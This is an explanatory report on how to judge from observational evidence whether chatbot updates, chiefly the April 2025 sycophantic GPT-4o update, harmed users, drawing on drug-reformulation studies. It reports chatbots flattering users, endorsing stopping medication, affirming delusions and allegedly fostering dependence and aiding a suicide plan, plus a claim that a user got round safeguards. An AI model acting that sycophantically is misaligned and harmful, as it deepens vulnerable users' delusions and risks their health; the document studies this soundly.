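# Inferring from observational data whether an AI model update harmed its users

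## What it means for a model update to harm users

Companies often change their AI chatbots by retraining the underlying model, rewriting its standing instructions, or moving users to another version, sometimes without telling anyone. A *model update* is any change to the deployed model or its instructions that alters how the chatbot answers, whether or not the model's name changes. Since 2025, users, families and journalists have blamed particular updates for delusions, emotional dependence and suicides. These claims are hard to check because researchers outside the companies seldom control who gets which version, or when. They mostly work from observational data, which are records that accumulated without an experiment, such as complaints, hospital notes and conversation logs.

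### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff monitored early use over the weekend, changed the system prompt (hidden instructions that precede every conversation) late on Sunday, and on Monday began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Free users got the earlier version back overnight and paying users had to wait until Tuesday, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). Most people had the update for about four days.

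OpenAI had changed the model's training. Developers shape a chatbot's manner partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For the April version, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company concluded that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. *Sycophancy* means flattering and agreeing with users whether or not they are right. The small number of users who tried the version before launch had seemed to like it.

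Users complained as soon as the update launched. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes a user who mockingly asked ChatGPT whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and was told that it had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects worse examples that users posted. ChatGPT endorsed one person's decision to stop taking medication and, after an hour of conversation, insisted that another was a divine messenger. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the last couple of updates had made the model "too sycophant-y and annoying".

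Two weeks earlier, on 10 April, ChatGPT had begun drawing on all of a user's past conversations if the user had a Plus or Pro account, according to the dates in OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024). In *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reports that the system keeps a detailed summary of earlier chats and inserts it into each new one. If a user had spent weeks on a grand theory of the universe, a new chat could therefore start with information about that theory. OpenAI wrote that memory had in some cases made the effects of sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory broadly increased sycophancy.

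### One name, many models

"GPT-4o harmed this person" is ambiguous because the name GPT-4o covers several versions of the model. OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, almost a year before the April update, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list changes to it in August, September and November 2024 and in January, March and April 2025. GPT-5 replaced it as the default in August 2025. OpenAI then brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers who had protested, and retired it in February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Those last users had sought the model out, so any rate of harm among them would be the rate for an unusual group.

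An *exposure* therefore has to name a version, a person and a stretch of time. Evidence about one exposure may not apply to another. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) sorted 137,154 posts from the main ChatGPT forum on Reddit by topic and checked whether trends changed at the dates of twelve major releases. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy and posts about emotional attachment to it both began to increase when GPT-4o was released in May 2024. An update released eleven months later cannot have started that increase. Dai and colleagues do not formally claim that the May 2024 release caused it either, and they point out that OpenAI launched related features around the same time, including an earlier form of memory and a more humanlike voice mode.

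The weeks just before the April update raise a similar difficulty. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that Altman and other executives were already receiving odd emails in March 2025 from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. At the end of April, OpenAI restored the version from late March, which Altman's complaint about the last couple of updates also covered. Comparing late April with May therefore means comparing two sycophantic versions, so if harm did not fall after the rollback, that would be only weak evidence that sycophancy is harmless.

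Epidemiologists know this problem from studies of drugs and surgery. They use the term *versions of treatment* for different things that a study lumps together as one exposure. *Extending the sufficient component cause model* explains that each version may affect the same person differently, so "the effect" has no single value to estimate. With ChatGPT, one person may also have used several versions during a single episode, since some users' episodes lasted weeks or months. A subscriber whose crisis came in mid-May 2025 had probably used the March version, the April version and then the March version again, with cross-chat memory running for most of that time. The dates below come from OpenAI's release notes and the accounts of memory, the rollback and GPT-5 already mentioned.

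| Date (2025) | Change in ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| 27 March | GPT-4o update, the version OpenAI later restored |
| 10 April | Memory of all past chats for Plus and Pro accounts |
| 16 April | New reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini |
| 24–25 April | GPT-4o update with the added feedback signal |
| 27–29 April | New system prompt, then return to the March version |
| 14 May | GPT-4.1 for paying users |
| 3 June | Lighter memory of recent chats for free users |
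| August | GPT-5 becomes the default |

### The comparison behind the claim

To claim that the April update harmed users is to claim that ChatGPT's users had more harmful events while they had the April version than the same users would have had over the same days if OpenAI had left the March version in place. Nobody can observe the second number, called the *counterfactual*, so researchers need a stand-in, either people who did not get the update or the same people at another time. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* requires exchangeability, meaning that exposed and unexposed people have the same potential outcomes on average. It also requires that each person could have ended up with or without the exposure. The April release makes that requirement hard to meet, since almost every user of the default model had the new version within two days.

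The comparison should use per-user rates, because raw counts can rise simply because a product gains users. The *per-user rate* is the number of harmful events divided by the total time that users at risk were observed. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users, who have 80 psychiatric crises over four weeks. That is 80 crises in 40 million user-weeks, or 2 per million. The company then updates the model while its user base grows to 15 million, and over the next four weeks users have 180 crises in 60 million user-weeks, or 3 per million. The count has risen by a factor of 2.25. The *rate ratio*, which is the per-user rate with the update divided by the rate without it, is 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5, provided that the old rate would have continued without the update. In that case, the larger user base would have had 120 crises without the update, so the update accounts for 60 of the 180.

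The answer also depends on which model users would have had without the update. Suppose an older, less flattering version had a rate of 1 per million. The update then has a rate ratio of 1.5 against its immediate predecessor and 3 against the older version. Both figures are correct, so a company could cite the first and a plaintiff the second.

### Outputs, conversations and lives

"Harm" can refer to a model's outputs, its conversations or their effects on people's lives, and an update can change one of these without changing the others. A *harmful output* is a single bad answer, such as praise for stopping medication. It may hurt nobody, because many of the worst answers from April 2025 went to people who were provoking the model to get a screenshot. A *harmful conversation* is a pattern over many messages, even if a reviewer would not flag any one of them. Nina Vasan, who directs a Stanford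 laboratory that tested GPT-5, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the model was better at detecting mental health problems but could not pick up harmful patterns over longer exchanges. *Harm to a person's life or health*, such as a hospital stay, a lost job or a death, happens outside the conversation.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports estimates about both the model's outputs and its users, which readers easily confuse. The company estimated that an update to GPT-5 led to 65% fewer answers that fell short of its own guidelines in difficult mental-health conversations, which is a finding about outputs. It also estimated that about 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. These two figures describe what users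 bring to or reveal in their chats. They include people who were ill before they used ChatGPT, and without an earlier figure for comparison, they cannot show an effect of any version. OpenAI also warns that because these events are so rare, small differences in measurement change the estimates substantially, and even an accurate detector may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

For harm to lives, the rate should count new events. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* distinguishes *incidence*, the new cases in a population over a set period, from *prevalence*, which includes everyone who has the condition during that period, whenever it began. A claim that an update caused psychosis is a claim about incidence. The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and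 three died. These are the relevant kind of harm, but the count has no denominator, and among hundreds of millions of users some would have had a crisis in those months whatever the model did.

### Why reported harms can rise

Any count of reported harms is the product of three factors:

**reported harms = users × risk per user × chance that a harm is recorded**

The expected number of reports is the number of users times the average risk of harm per user times the chance that a harm is recorded. Only the risk bears on whether the update was dangerous, and it can't be determined from the count of reports alone. If the number of users grows by half and the chance of recording rises from 1% to 3%, reports rise 4.5-fold even if no one's risk changes.

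User growth is the simplest alternative explanation for a rise in the number of harms after an update. ChatGPT grew from 500 million weekly users in spring 2025 to 700 million by the time OpenAI published *How people are using ChatGPT*. Dividing by the number of users corrects for this growth, if the company discloses that number.

The average rate of harm can rise because of a *user-mix shift*, a change in who uses the product or for what. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that messages unrelated to work had grown from 53% to more than 70% of use. Among users whose first names allowed a guess, the share with typically feminine names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025, and by May 2025 adoption was growing over four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest. Suppose people who use a chatbot for work have 1 crisis per million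 user-weeks and people who use it for personal advice have 5. If the advice-seekers go from a fifth of users to two fifths, the average rate rises from 1.8 to 2.6, a rate ratio of 1.44, although no individual is at greater risk than before. But the update may cause part of such a shift. If a warmer model leads someone who came for help with spreadsheets to talk every night about a failing marriage, the new use is a step between the update and the harm, and adjusting for it would hide the effect.

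Recording can also change. A *reporting wave* is a rise in reports that occurs because people have become readier to report. Drug regulators have long dealt with such waves. The US regulator, the FDA, warns that publicity and time on the market both influence which adverse events are reported to its database, and that nobody can calculate incidence from it. In New Zealand, for example, about 45,000 patients had to switch to a new generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine in 2017. MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020), in *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, counted an average of 6 adverse reaction reports a month before any press coverage. The average was about 79 in the four months when television news ran stories about patients who felt worse, although the tablets were the same throughout. Reports of suicidal thoughts, which the bulletins had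 mentioned, rose from fewer than one a month to 24.

*Detection bias* comes from how investigators look for harm. OpenAI was not searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress in spring 2025 but later began to, so a count of detected cases would have risen from almost nothing even if users' distress had stayed level. Harm can also go unrecorded. According to *Pharmacovigilance in Israel*, when the composition of a thyroid medicine changed in Israel in 2011, health professionals did not know about the change and so did not attribute their patients' symptoms to it. Chatbot users are often similarly unaware of updates. OpenAI expected its April update to be subtle and did not proactively announce it. If a less noticeable update did harm, there might be hardly any reports that name it.

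Other product changes are a different kind of rival explanation, because they may have raised the true risk of harm. Memory, new reasoning models and the sycophantic update all arrived within about two weeks in April 2025. Memory is a possible *confounder*, something that affects both who is exposed, or when, and how often harm occurs or is recorded. Paying users got it first, just before the update, and it may have deepened delusions by itself. It may also have made the update worse than it would have been alone. Release dates cannot distinguish between these two possibilities.

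Media attention is the most awkward of these explanations. On 30 April, Willison (2025) wrote that he had already heard from several journalists who wanted to cover the problem. News stories can inflate the number of reports, as in New Zealand, but they can also change what people do and feel. MacKrill and colleagues interpret their own result as a nocebo effect, in which people who expect side effects notice ordinary symptoms and blame the drug. They also cite research linking bad press about statins in Denmark to patients stopping treatment, and then to more heart attacks and cardiac deaths. Similarly, people who read stories about a chatbot could stop using it, or start using it to see whether it will call them a prophet. Either response would change the number of users and the average risk.

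Some of the news coverage exists because people were harmed. An analyst who adjusts for the volume of coverage will therefore remove part of the effect along with the noise, but one who ignores it will mistake reports prompted by publicity for additional harm. It helps to date each case by when the trouble began instead of when it was reported, since an update in April cannot have triggered delusions that began in February. But in many cases that date depends on the memory of users and relatives who have since read the coverage.

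## Case reports, complaints and lawsuits

### Accounts gathered by a support group

Much of the public evidence about harm from chatbots comes from people who chose to come forward. On 7 August 2025 the Human Line Project, a support group in Montreal, began collecting their accounts through a form on its website. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed the responses received by 2 February 2026. Removing duplicates and responses with too little detail left 185 of the 237. Users wrote 95 of these, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote 90.

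A pair of raters with clinical experience read each account and coded whether it mentioned particular symptoms, beliefs and consequences. A third rater settled disagreements. The raters found delusions in 102 accounts, and in 50 of those the chatbot had affirmed the person's beliefs. Thirty-nine people were hospitalized, and four died by suicide. About two thirds of the accounts concerned ChatGPT.

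The coding was difficult because short accounts written afterwards often don't say how firmly someone held a belief. Two raters agreed on whether delusions were present in 71% of accounts, a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, where 0 means no agreement beyond chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Raters found a loss of insight in 60% of the accounts by relatives and others but only 22% of those by users, who may not recognise their own delusions.

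Only 86 accounts gave the month and year the harm began, and most of those dates fell in the second and third quarters of 2025. Morrin and colleagues note that OpenAI released both the sycophantic GPT-4o update and cross-chat memory in April 2025. They add that the cluster may just reflect growing use of chatbots.

The timing of the survey could also have produced the cluster. People are more likely to find a support group during a crisis or soon after it than a year later. People whose trouble began shortly before the survey closed had little time to recognise it and fill in the form. The table uses invented reporting shares to show what could happen if 1,000 episodes began in every quarter.

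| Quarter in which harm began | Episodes | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | 1,000 | 0.5% | 5 |
| October–December 2024 | 1,000 | 1% | 10 |
| January–March 2025 | 1,000 | 2% | 20 |
| April–June 2025 | 1,000 | 4% | 40 |
| July–September 2025 | 1,000 | 4% | 40 |
| October–December 2025 | 1,000 | 2% | 20 |

Reports peak in mid-2025 even though the risk never changes. If the group had opened the same form a year later, this kind of peak would also have come a year later, but a peak caused by an update would not have moved.

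The April update was also too short-lived to explain the cluster by itself. Most people had it for about four days, while the onsets were spread over six months. Blaming GPT-4o for the whole cluster means also blaming the late-March version that OpenAI restored, or assuming that a few days of flattery started delusions that took months to become obvious. The form for relatives included a question about which chatbot the person had used, but not which version, so their accounts are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

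### App reviews matched to versions

App reviews avoid the problem of memory, because each one has a date and a version number. In *The Day My Chatbot Changed*, Munira and Manikonda (2026) collected 210,840 Google Play reviews, from May 2023 to September 2025, of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters. They called a version of the app a "shock" if its average rating was more than 0.3 stars above or below the previous version's.

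They chose 0.3 because it was roughly the average size of the change from one version to the next. This is a low threshold. If the changes were pure noise and followed a bell curve, about four versions in ten would still exceed it and count as shocks. The rule also ignores how many reviews each version received. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 stars and two versions have 25 reviews each, their averages would typically differ by about a third of a star by chance alone. A sounder rule would compare each change with the change expected by chance for that number of reviews.

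In the 53,927 one- and two-star reviews, people complained mostly about content filters, login failures, advertising and paid features, technical faults, and conversations that had become repetitive or forgetful. A common phrase was "bring back old c.ai". Some reviewers wrote about addiction, loneliness and mental illness. Munira and Manikonda found phrases on these subjects by searching for the word "mental" in reviews of all versions together, so the phrases can't show whether addiction was linked to a particular release. Angry and sad language was only slightly more common in negative reviews of shock versions than in those of other versions.

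Using such reviews as evidence of harm has two further problems. First, the app version doesn't necessarily identify the model, because a company can change the model on its own servers without releasing a new app. Second, ratings measure whether people like a product, and people may like a sycophantic model, as OpenAI's early testers liked the April update. An analyst who looked for harmful updates by looking for falls in ratings could easily miss a sycophantic update and flag the one that corrected it.

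### Reporting waves after two drug reformulations

Nobody has yet checked chatbot complaints against the health of a whole population of users, but researchers have done this for drugs. Two reformulations of levothyroxine, a synthetic thyroid hormone, closely resemble software updates. In each case, the manufacturer kept the name and active ingredient but changed the other ingredients. Almost all patients moved to the new tablets within months, many without knowing, and had no ready alternative.

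The first change affected Eltroxin, which about 70,000 New Zealanders took. Pharmacies began to receive the new tablets around September 2007. According to *The Eltroxin formulation change*, an analysis by Medsafe, the country's drug regulator, the national monitoring centre had received 14 reports about thyroxine between 1973 and late 2007. By the end of August 2008 it had received 663 about the new tablets, 622 of them after newspapers and television began covering the story in mid-June.

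*Impact of television coverage on the number and type of symptoms reported*, by Faasse, Gamble and colleagues, compared daily reports in the month before and the month after each of three television stories. The median rose from 0 to 13.5 symptoms a day after the first story and from 6 to 18.5 after the second. The third story had little effect. The study has no comparison group, and journalists tend to cover a story when interest is already growing. But growing interest alone would not explain why, after the second story, only the symptoms that the programme had mentioned increased significantly. Reporting was also higher where local coverage was heavier. Auckland, where the local media paid little attention, has about 31% of the population and produced 16% of the reports, while three regions whose newspapers covered the story heavily have 22% of the population and produced 41%.

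Other evidence nonetheless supported some of the complaints. The monitoring centre received 41 reports in the eight months before the coverage, compared with 14 in the previous 34 years. The complaints described in *Pharmacovigilance in Israel* also came before doctors knew of the change, so publicity cannot explain every case. In New Zealand, 92 reports described an improvement after the patient stopped taking the new tablets, and 30 described symptoms that returned when the patient resumed them. Medsafe found this pattern mostly in allergic reactions and stomach complaints, and concluded that the tablets had probably caused those. Blood tests showed that some other patients had too little thyroid hormone, and these patients recovered when their doctors adjusted the dose. The eye pain and headaches that many people reported remained unexplained.

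France had a larger wave of reports. About 3 million people there take levothyroxine, and in spring 2017 nearly all switched to a new formula of the brand Levothyrox. Patients reported about 32,000 adverse effects in 2017, 42% of the year's total for all drugs, and most concerned the new formula, according to *Monitoring Adverse Drug Events in Web Forums*. The French regulator, ANSM, estimated that 1.43% of the new formula's users had reported an effect. It found the same kinds of symptoms as with the old formula, but at a "totally unexpected" frequency.

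Dray-Spira, Colas and colleagues (2019), in *Conséquences du passage à la nouvelle formule du Lévothyrox en France*, then tested the complaints against national insurance records. They matched 1,037,553 patients who received the new formula between April and June 2017 with the same number who had received the old one a year earlier. Most patients had taken the drug in both years, so the researchers divided them at random so that nobody appeared in both groups. They matched the pairs on age, sex, dose, reason for treatment and prescription date, and followed each person until the end of the year. They also compared 2016 with 2017 in the same way for almost 250,000 people who took diabetes tablets but not Levothyrox, because a bad flu season or a change in hospital coding would affect those people too.

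The table gives their hazard ratios, which compare how quickly events occurred in 2017 and in 2016. A value of 1 means no difference.

| Outcome | Levothyrox patients | Diabetes patients |
|---|---|---|
| Any hospital stay | 0.95 | 1.01 |
| Sick leave of at least 7 days (under-65s) | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Visit to a general practitioner | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| Visit to an endocrinologist | 1.14 | 1.07 |
| Use of benzodiazepines (sedatives) | 0.98 | 0.94 |

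The new Levothyrox formula did not put more people in hospital, and deaths did not rise (ratio 0.98, 95% confidence interval 0.94 to 1.02). But Levothyrox patients saw doctors more often. They also used more sedatives than expected from the trend among diabetes patients.

The timing of the extra visits is the most useful result for anyone studying chatbots. From May to July, about as many patients saw a general practitioner or endocrinologist as in the year before. The number was 4% higher in August, 7% in September and 12% in October, and then it returned to normal. The pattern was the same whether patients started the new tablets in April, May or June. If the tablets had caused the extra visits after a fixed delay, patients who started in April should have seen their doctors about two months before those who started in June. The simultaneous rise suggests a cause that reached everyone at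 once, possibly press coverage, which was heaviest from August to October. Alternative brands also became available in October, which could explain some of that month's rise, because some patients would have needed a doctor to prescribe one.

Patients, however, most often dated the start of their adverse effects to June and July, soon after the switch. Either many people felt ill for weeks before seeing a doctor, or they later attributed ordinary symptoms to the change after reading about it. The onset dates in the Human Line Project's survey are ambiguous in the same way.

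The French study doesn't show that all the complaints were unfounded. Dray-Spira and colleagues point out that insurance records don't capture tiredness or hair loss unless they lead to treatment. Patients who gave up the new formula took sick leave at an 11% higher rate (measured as a hazard ratio) than their matches from the year before, which could reflect real side effects or worry. Averages can also hide differences between patients. According to a question in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, a 2019 reanalysis suggested that nearly 60% of patients might respond differently to the two formulas. That wouldn't necessarily make them ill, but because the drug needs precise dosing, it makes some of the reported thyroid problems plausible. So the records contradict the claim that the new formula caused widespread serious illness, but leave open whether it made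 a smaller number of people feel worse.

### What a single case can show

In some respects, cases involving chatbots offer better evidence than cases involving drugs. A patient may not remember which tablets they took and when, but a chat transcript records every message and its time. It can show whether the user or the chatbot first proposed a delusional idea, and whether the chatbot then agreed, objected or suggested seeing a doctor. If the company discloses which version produced each answer, the transcript also shows when the user was exposed to the update.

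Timing gives stronger evidence that an update did not start a delusion than that it did. If the delusion already appears in messages sent before the update, the update cannot have started it, though it may have made it worse. If the first sign appears on 26 April 2025, the April update could have started the delusion, but so could other events that week.

Pharmacologists also look at what happens when a patient stops taking a drug (*dechallenge*) and when the patient takes it again (*rechallenge*), as in the Eltroxin reports. Improvement after stopping is weaker evidence than it seems, because some episodes would have ended anyway. Suppose half of all chatbot-related episodes would end within four months even if the person kept using the chatbot, with the same chance of ending each month. About one in six people who quit would then recover within a month even if quitting had no effect. People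 also tend to stop when relatives intervene or a hospital takes their phone away, and by then they are often receiving medication and sleeping properly, which could also explain the improvement.

A relapse after returning to the chatbot is more informative, especially if it happens repeatedly. But a person may return to the chatbot because a new episode has already started. The Eltroxin patients also knew which tablets they were taking, so expectation may have caused some of the 30 recurrences. A test that avoided this problem would conceal the version from the user, but no doctor could ethically give a recovering patient a model suspected of causing psychosis.

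When OpenAI withdrew the April update, it gave chatbot users a kind of dechallenge (removal of the suspected cause) that drug patients seldom get, because the model changed for people who had not decided to stop anything. Someone who improved in the following days without cutting down their use, seeing a doctor or hearing about the rollback would be stronger evidence against the update than someone who improved after quitting. That would still be only one case, and the version the person went back to was also sycophantic.

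### What the lawsuits allege

Lawyers select the cases they bring, so lawsuits are an even less representative sample than a support group's survey. But lawsuits can force a company to disclose transcripts and internal documents. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, brought the best-known suit over GPT-4o. They allege that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to foster dependence through memory, humanlike sympathy and constant agreement, that the model helped their son plan his death, and that the company cut safety testing short to launch before a rival.

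OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit, the company argued that Raine had had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT, that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken the terms of use by getting around its safeguards. His earlier suicidal thoughts are relevant to what would have happened without GPT-4o. Whether he broke the terms of use is relevant to who is responsible, but not to whether the chatbot's replies contributed to his death.

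Raine died on 11 April, about two weeks before OpenAI released the sycophantic update, so his death cannot be evidence about that version, whatever a court decides about GPT-4o's design.

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes 13 more complaints, filed on 13 and 14 October 2026. Four came from individuals represented by Tech Justice Law, an advocacy organisation. It had already filed a dozen with other lawyers, and many of those now form a single coordinated proceeding in California. Eight came from state attorneys general, who mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were harmful. The attorneys general cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company manipulates users to increase engagement and build dependence.

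The eight state suits share lawyers and long identical passages, so each adds little independent evidence to the others. They also concern what OpenAI told consumers, which the states may be able to prove without showing that a particular version injured a particular person. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) observes that untested allegations and single cases cannot represent the population of users or establish causation. Only seven of the 119 articles it reviewed dealt specifically with delusions or psychosis linked to chatbots.

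### Does a rate ratio above two prove causation?

A civil plaintiff usually has to show that the defendant's product more likely than not caused the injury. U.S. courts have sometimes translated this standard into a statistical threshold. In 1995 a federal appeals court, applying California law, rejected claims that the morning-sickness drug Bendectin had caused birth defects, partly because the plaintiffs' experts could not show that it more than doubled the risk.

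The reasoning uses the share of exposed cases that would not have occurred without the exposure:

**probability of causation = (rate ratio − 1) ÷ rate ratio**

With a rate ratio of 2, half of the cases among exposed people are extra, so a randomly chosen case has a 50% chance of being one of them. With a higher ratio, the chance is more than 50%. In the earlier example, a chatbot's users had 180 crises after an update when 120 were expected. The rate ratio was 1.5, so a randomly chosen crisis had a one in three chance of being extra, and on this argument none of the 180 people could win a lawsuit.

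The probability depends on which version the update is compared with. The same update had a rate ratio of 3 against an older version that flattered users less, which raises the probability to two thirds. A court would have to decide which model the company should have been offering before anyone applied the formula.

A ratio of 1.5 can also be an average across groups with very different risks. Suppose 60 of the 180 crises happened to people who talked to the chatbot through the night, and only 10 of those would have happened without the update. The other 120 happened to people who used it lightly, and 110 would have happened anyway. The overall ratio is still 1.5, but the probability of causation is 83% for the night-time users and 8% for the rest. A plaintiff should therefore rely on the ratio for people like themselves, if anyone has measured it.

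An update may also prevent some crises while causing others. If it prevented 30 of the expected 120 and caused 90 new ones, the total would again be 180, but the update would have caused half of them instead of a third. The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins raised the related objection in the late 1980s that an exposure can bring forward an illness that would have occurred later anyway. If an update moved some breakdowns from autumn to spring, a count over the whole year might show no increase, even though the update made each of those people ill months earlier.

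An unbiased ratio above 2 that applies to the plaintiff supports "more likely than not", but given these objections, a ratio below 2 does not show the opposite. A ratio based on complaint counts could be biased, because a wave of reporting could push it above 2 without any increase in harm. An estimate of 2.2 with a confidence interval from 0.9 to 5 would be little better as evidence.

Evidence from an individual case can raise or lower the probability that the update caused the crisis. With a rate ratio of 1.5, the odds that the update caused a given crisis start at 1 to 2, a probability of 33%. Suppose a transcript shows that the chatbot introduced the delusional idea, and that this happens four times as often in crises caused by an update as in other crises. The odds become 4 to 2, and the probability rises to 67%. A transcript that showed the same delusion fully formed before the update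 would lower the probability.

No one yet knows how much more often that feature appears in the crises an update caused, so an expert witness who offers a figure is guessing. The rate ratio is easier to estimate in principle, but estimating it requires a count of crises that does not depend on who decides to complain.

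## Medical records before and after a release

Hospital records include people who never thought of complaining about a chatbot, because clinicians write notes on every patient they treat. But a chatbot appears in those notes only if someone mentions it and the clinician thinks it worth writing down.

### Twenty-eight cases at Vanderbilt

In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) studied the records of 215,712 patients who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville between 1 December 2022, just after ChatGPT's launch, and 15 April 2026. They searched progress notes for words connected with AI and kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder. Two raters then read the notes and discarded chance matches, which left 73 patients.

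The notes for 17 of these patients described neutral chatbot use, such as looking up recipes. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use. The remaining 28 had what the researchers call *AI psychosis*, meaning that chatbot use had apparently worsened their psychotic symptoms. Seventeen patients in this last group were having their first psychotic episode. The raters judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the group and set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three.

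Twenty-eight patients out of 215,712 is 0.013%. This figure isn't comparable to OpenAI's estimate of how many weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, although Bergson and colleagues write that the two converge. The first is a share of psychiatric patients over more than three years, while the second is a share of chatbot users in a single week. The 0.013% also isn't a per-user rate, because nobody knows how many of the 215,712 patients used a chatbot. Estimates of how many psychiatric patients turn to chatbots for their mental health are still largely absent, according to *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*.

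Clinicians documented 24 of the 28 cases after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Bergson and colleagues write that this timing coincides with the model's documented sycophancy, but that their design cannot establish causation. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) repeated the point about coincidence but left out the caveat about causation.

### How many cases to expect after the release

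Whether 24 out of 28 is a lot depends on how many would have come after the release if GPT-4o had made no difference.

The simplest estimate assumes that a case is equally likely in every month. About 23 of the study's 40.5 months came after the release on 13 May 2024, so about 16 of the 28 cases (28 × 23 ÷ 40.5) should fall after it. If 16 were the right expectation, 24 or more would occur by chance only about once in 800 tries, and the release would look dangerous.

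Weighting each month by its number of users gives a better estimate than counting months equally, because far more people used ChatGPT in a month of 2025 than in a month of 2023. OpenAI has announced that number only occasionally. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and 300 million in December 2024, according to Windows Central's *ChatGPT surpasses 300 million weekly users*. Willison's *OpenAI says ChatGPT usage has doubled since last year* (2024) gives 200 million for late August 2024, and Android Authority's *ChatGPT's weekly user base has exceeded the entire US population* (2025) gives 400 million for February 2025. The head of ChatGPT, quoted by Willison (2025), gave 500 million for the end of March and about 700 million for early August. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025) puts the August figure at nearly 800 million, with growth possibly slowing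 afterwards.

The table's figures are based on the assumption that the number of users started at zero, grew linearly between announcements, and stayed at 800 million from early August 2025. A *user-month* is one weekly user over one month.

| Period | Months | Average weekly users (millions) | User-months (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 to early November 2023 | 11.2 | 50 | 560 |
| Early November 2023 to 13 May 2024 | 6.2 | 132 | 820 |
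| **Total before GPT-4o** | **17.4** | | **1,380** |
| 13 May to end of August 2024 | 3.5 | 182 | 640 |
| September to early December 2024 | 3.2 | 250 | 800 |
| Early December 2024 to late February 2025 | 2.6 | 350 | 910 |
| Late February to end of March 2025 | 1.3 | 450 | 590 |
| April to early August 2025 | 4.1 | 600 | 2,460 |
| Early August 2025 to 15 April 2026 | 8.4 | 800 | 6,720 |
| **Total after GPT-4o** | **23.1** | | **12,120** |

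About 90% of the user-time falls after the release, so if the risk per user had never changed, about 25 of the 28 cases should have come after it. The clinicians recorded 24. The estimate is least certain for 2023, because the first weekly user figure dates from November of that year. But even assuming 100 million weekly users from ChatGPT's first day, which is impossibly high, the expected number would still be 24.

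So the 24 cases don't suggest that GPT-4o raised the risk per user, but they aren't good evidence that it didn't. The rate ratio is (24 ÷ 12,120) ÷ (4 ÷ 1,380), or about 0.7, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.2 to 2.7. With only four cases before the release, the data are consistent with both a large fall in risk and a doubling.

### What the user-time estimate leaves out

The number of ChatGPT users worldwide is a rough proxy for use among people who might go to a hospital in Tennessee. Use has grown fastest in Africa and Asia since July 2023, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), so the worldwide figures overstate the growth in American use. The regional figures for the United States in OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) start only in 2025, too late to correct for this.

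Surveys allow a rough adjustment for growth in use. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that the share of U.S. adults who say they ever use ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2023 to 23% in 2024, 34% in 2025 and 44% in February 2026, though the wording of the question changed in the last survey. When the months are weighted by these shares, about three quarters of the use falls after the release, so the expected number of cases after it is 21. The rate ratio is then about 2, but the confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 8, and chance would produce 24 or more cases about one time in eight.

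The survey probably errs in the opposite direction from the worldwide counts, because it gives the same weight to someone who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 and someone who now talks to it every night. OpenAI also found that users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than when they joined. If risk rises with use, the expected number is higher than 21.

Also, only 15 of the 28 cases mention ChatGPT. The other 13 patients may have used it too, but if they used a rival product instead, the date of GPT-4o's release is irrelevant to their illness. Bergson and colleagues don't report how many of the 15 cases came after the release.

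A case recorded after GPT-4o's release did not necessarily involve GPT-4o. More than half of the user-time in the later period falls after early August 2025, about when GPT-5 became the default. The sycophancy that Bergson and colleagues cite is the problem OpenAI described after the short-lived update of April 2025. Splitting the cases at May 2024 compares ChatGPT's first year and a half with everything that followed. To test a particular version, the researchers would have to find out which one each patient was using when the symptoms got worse.

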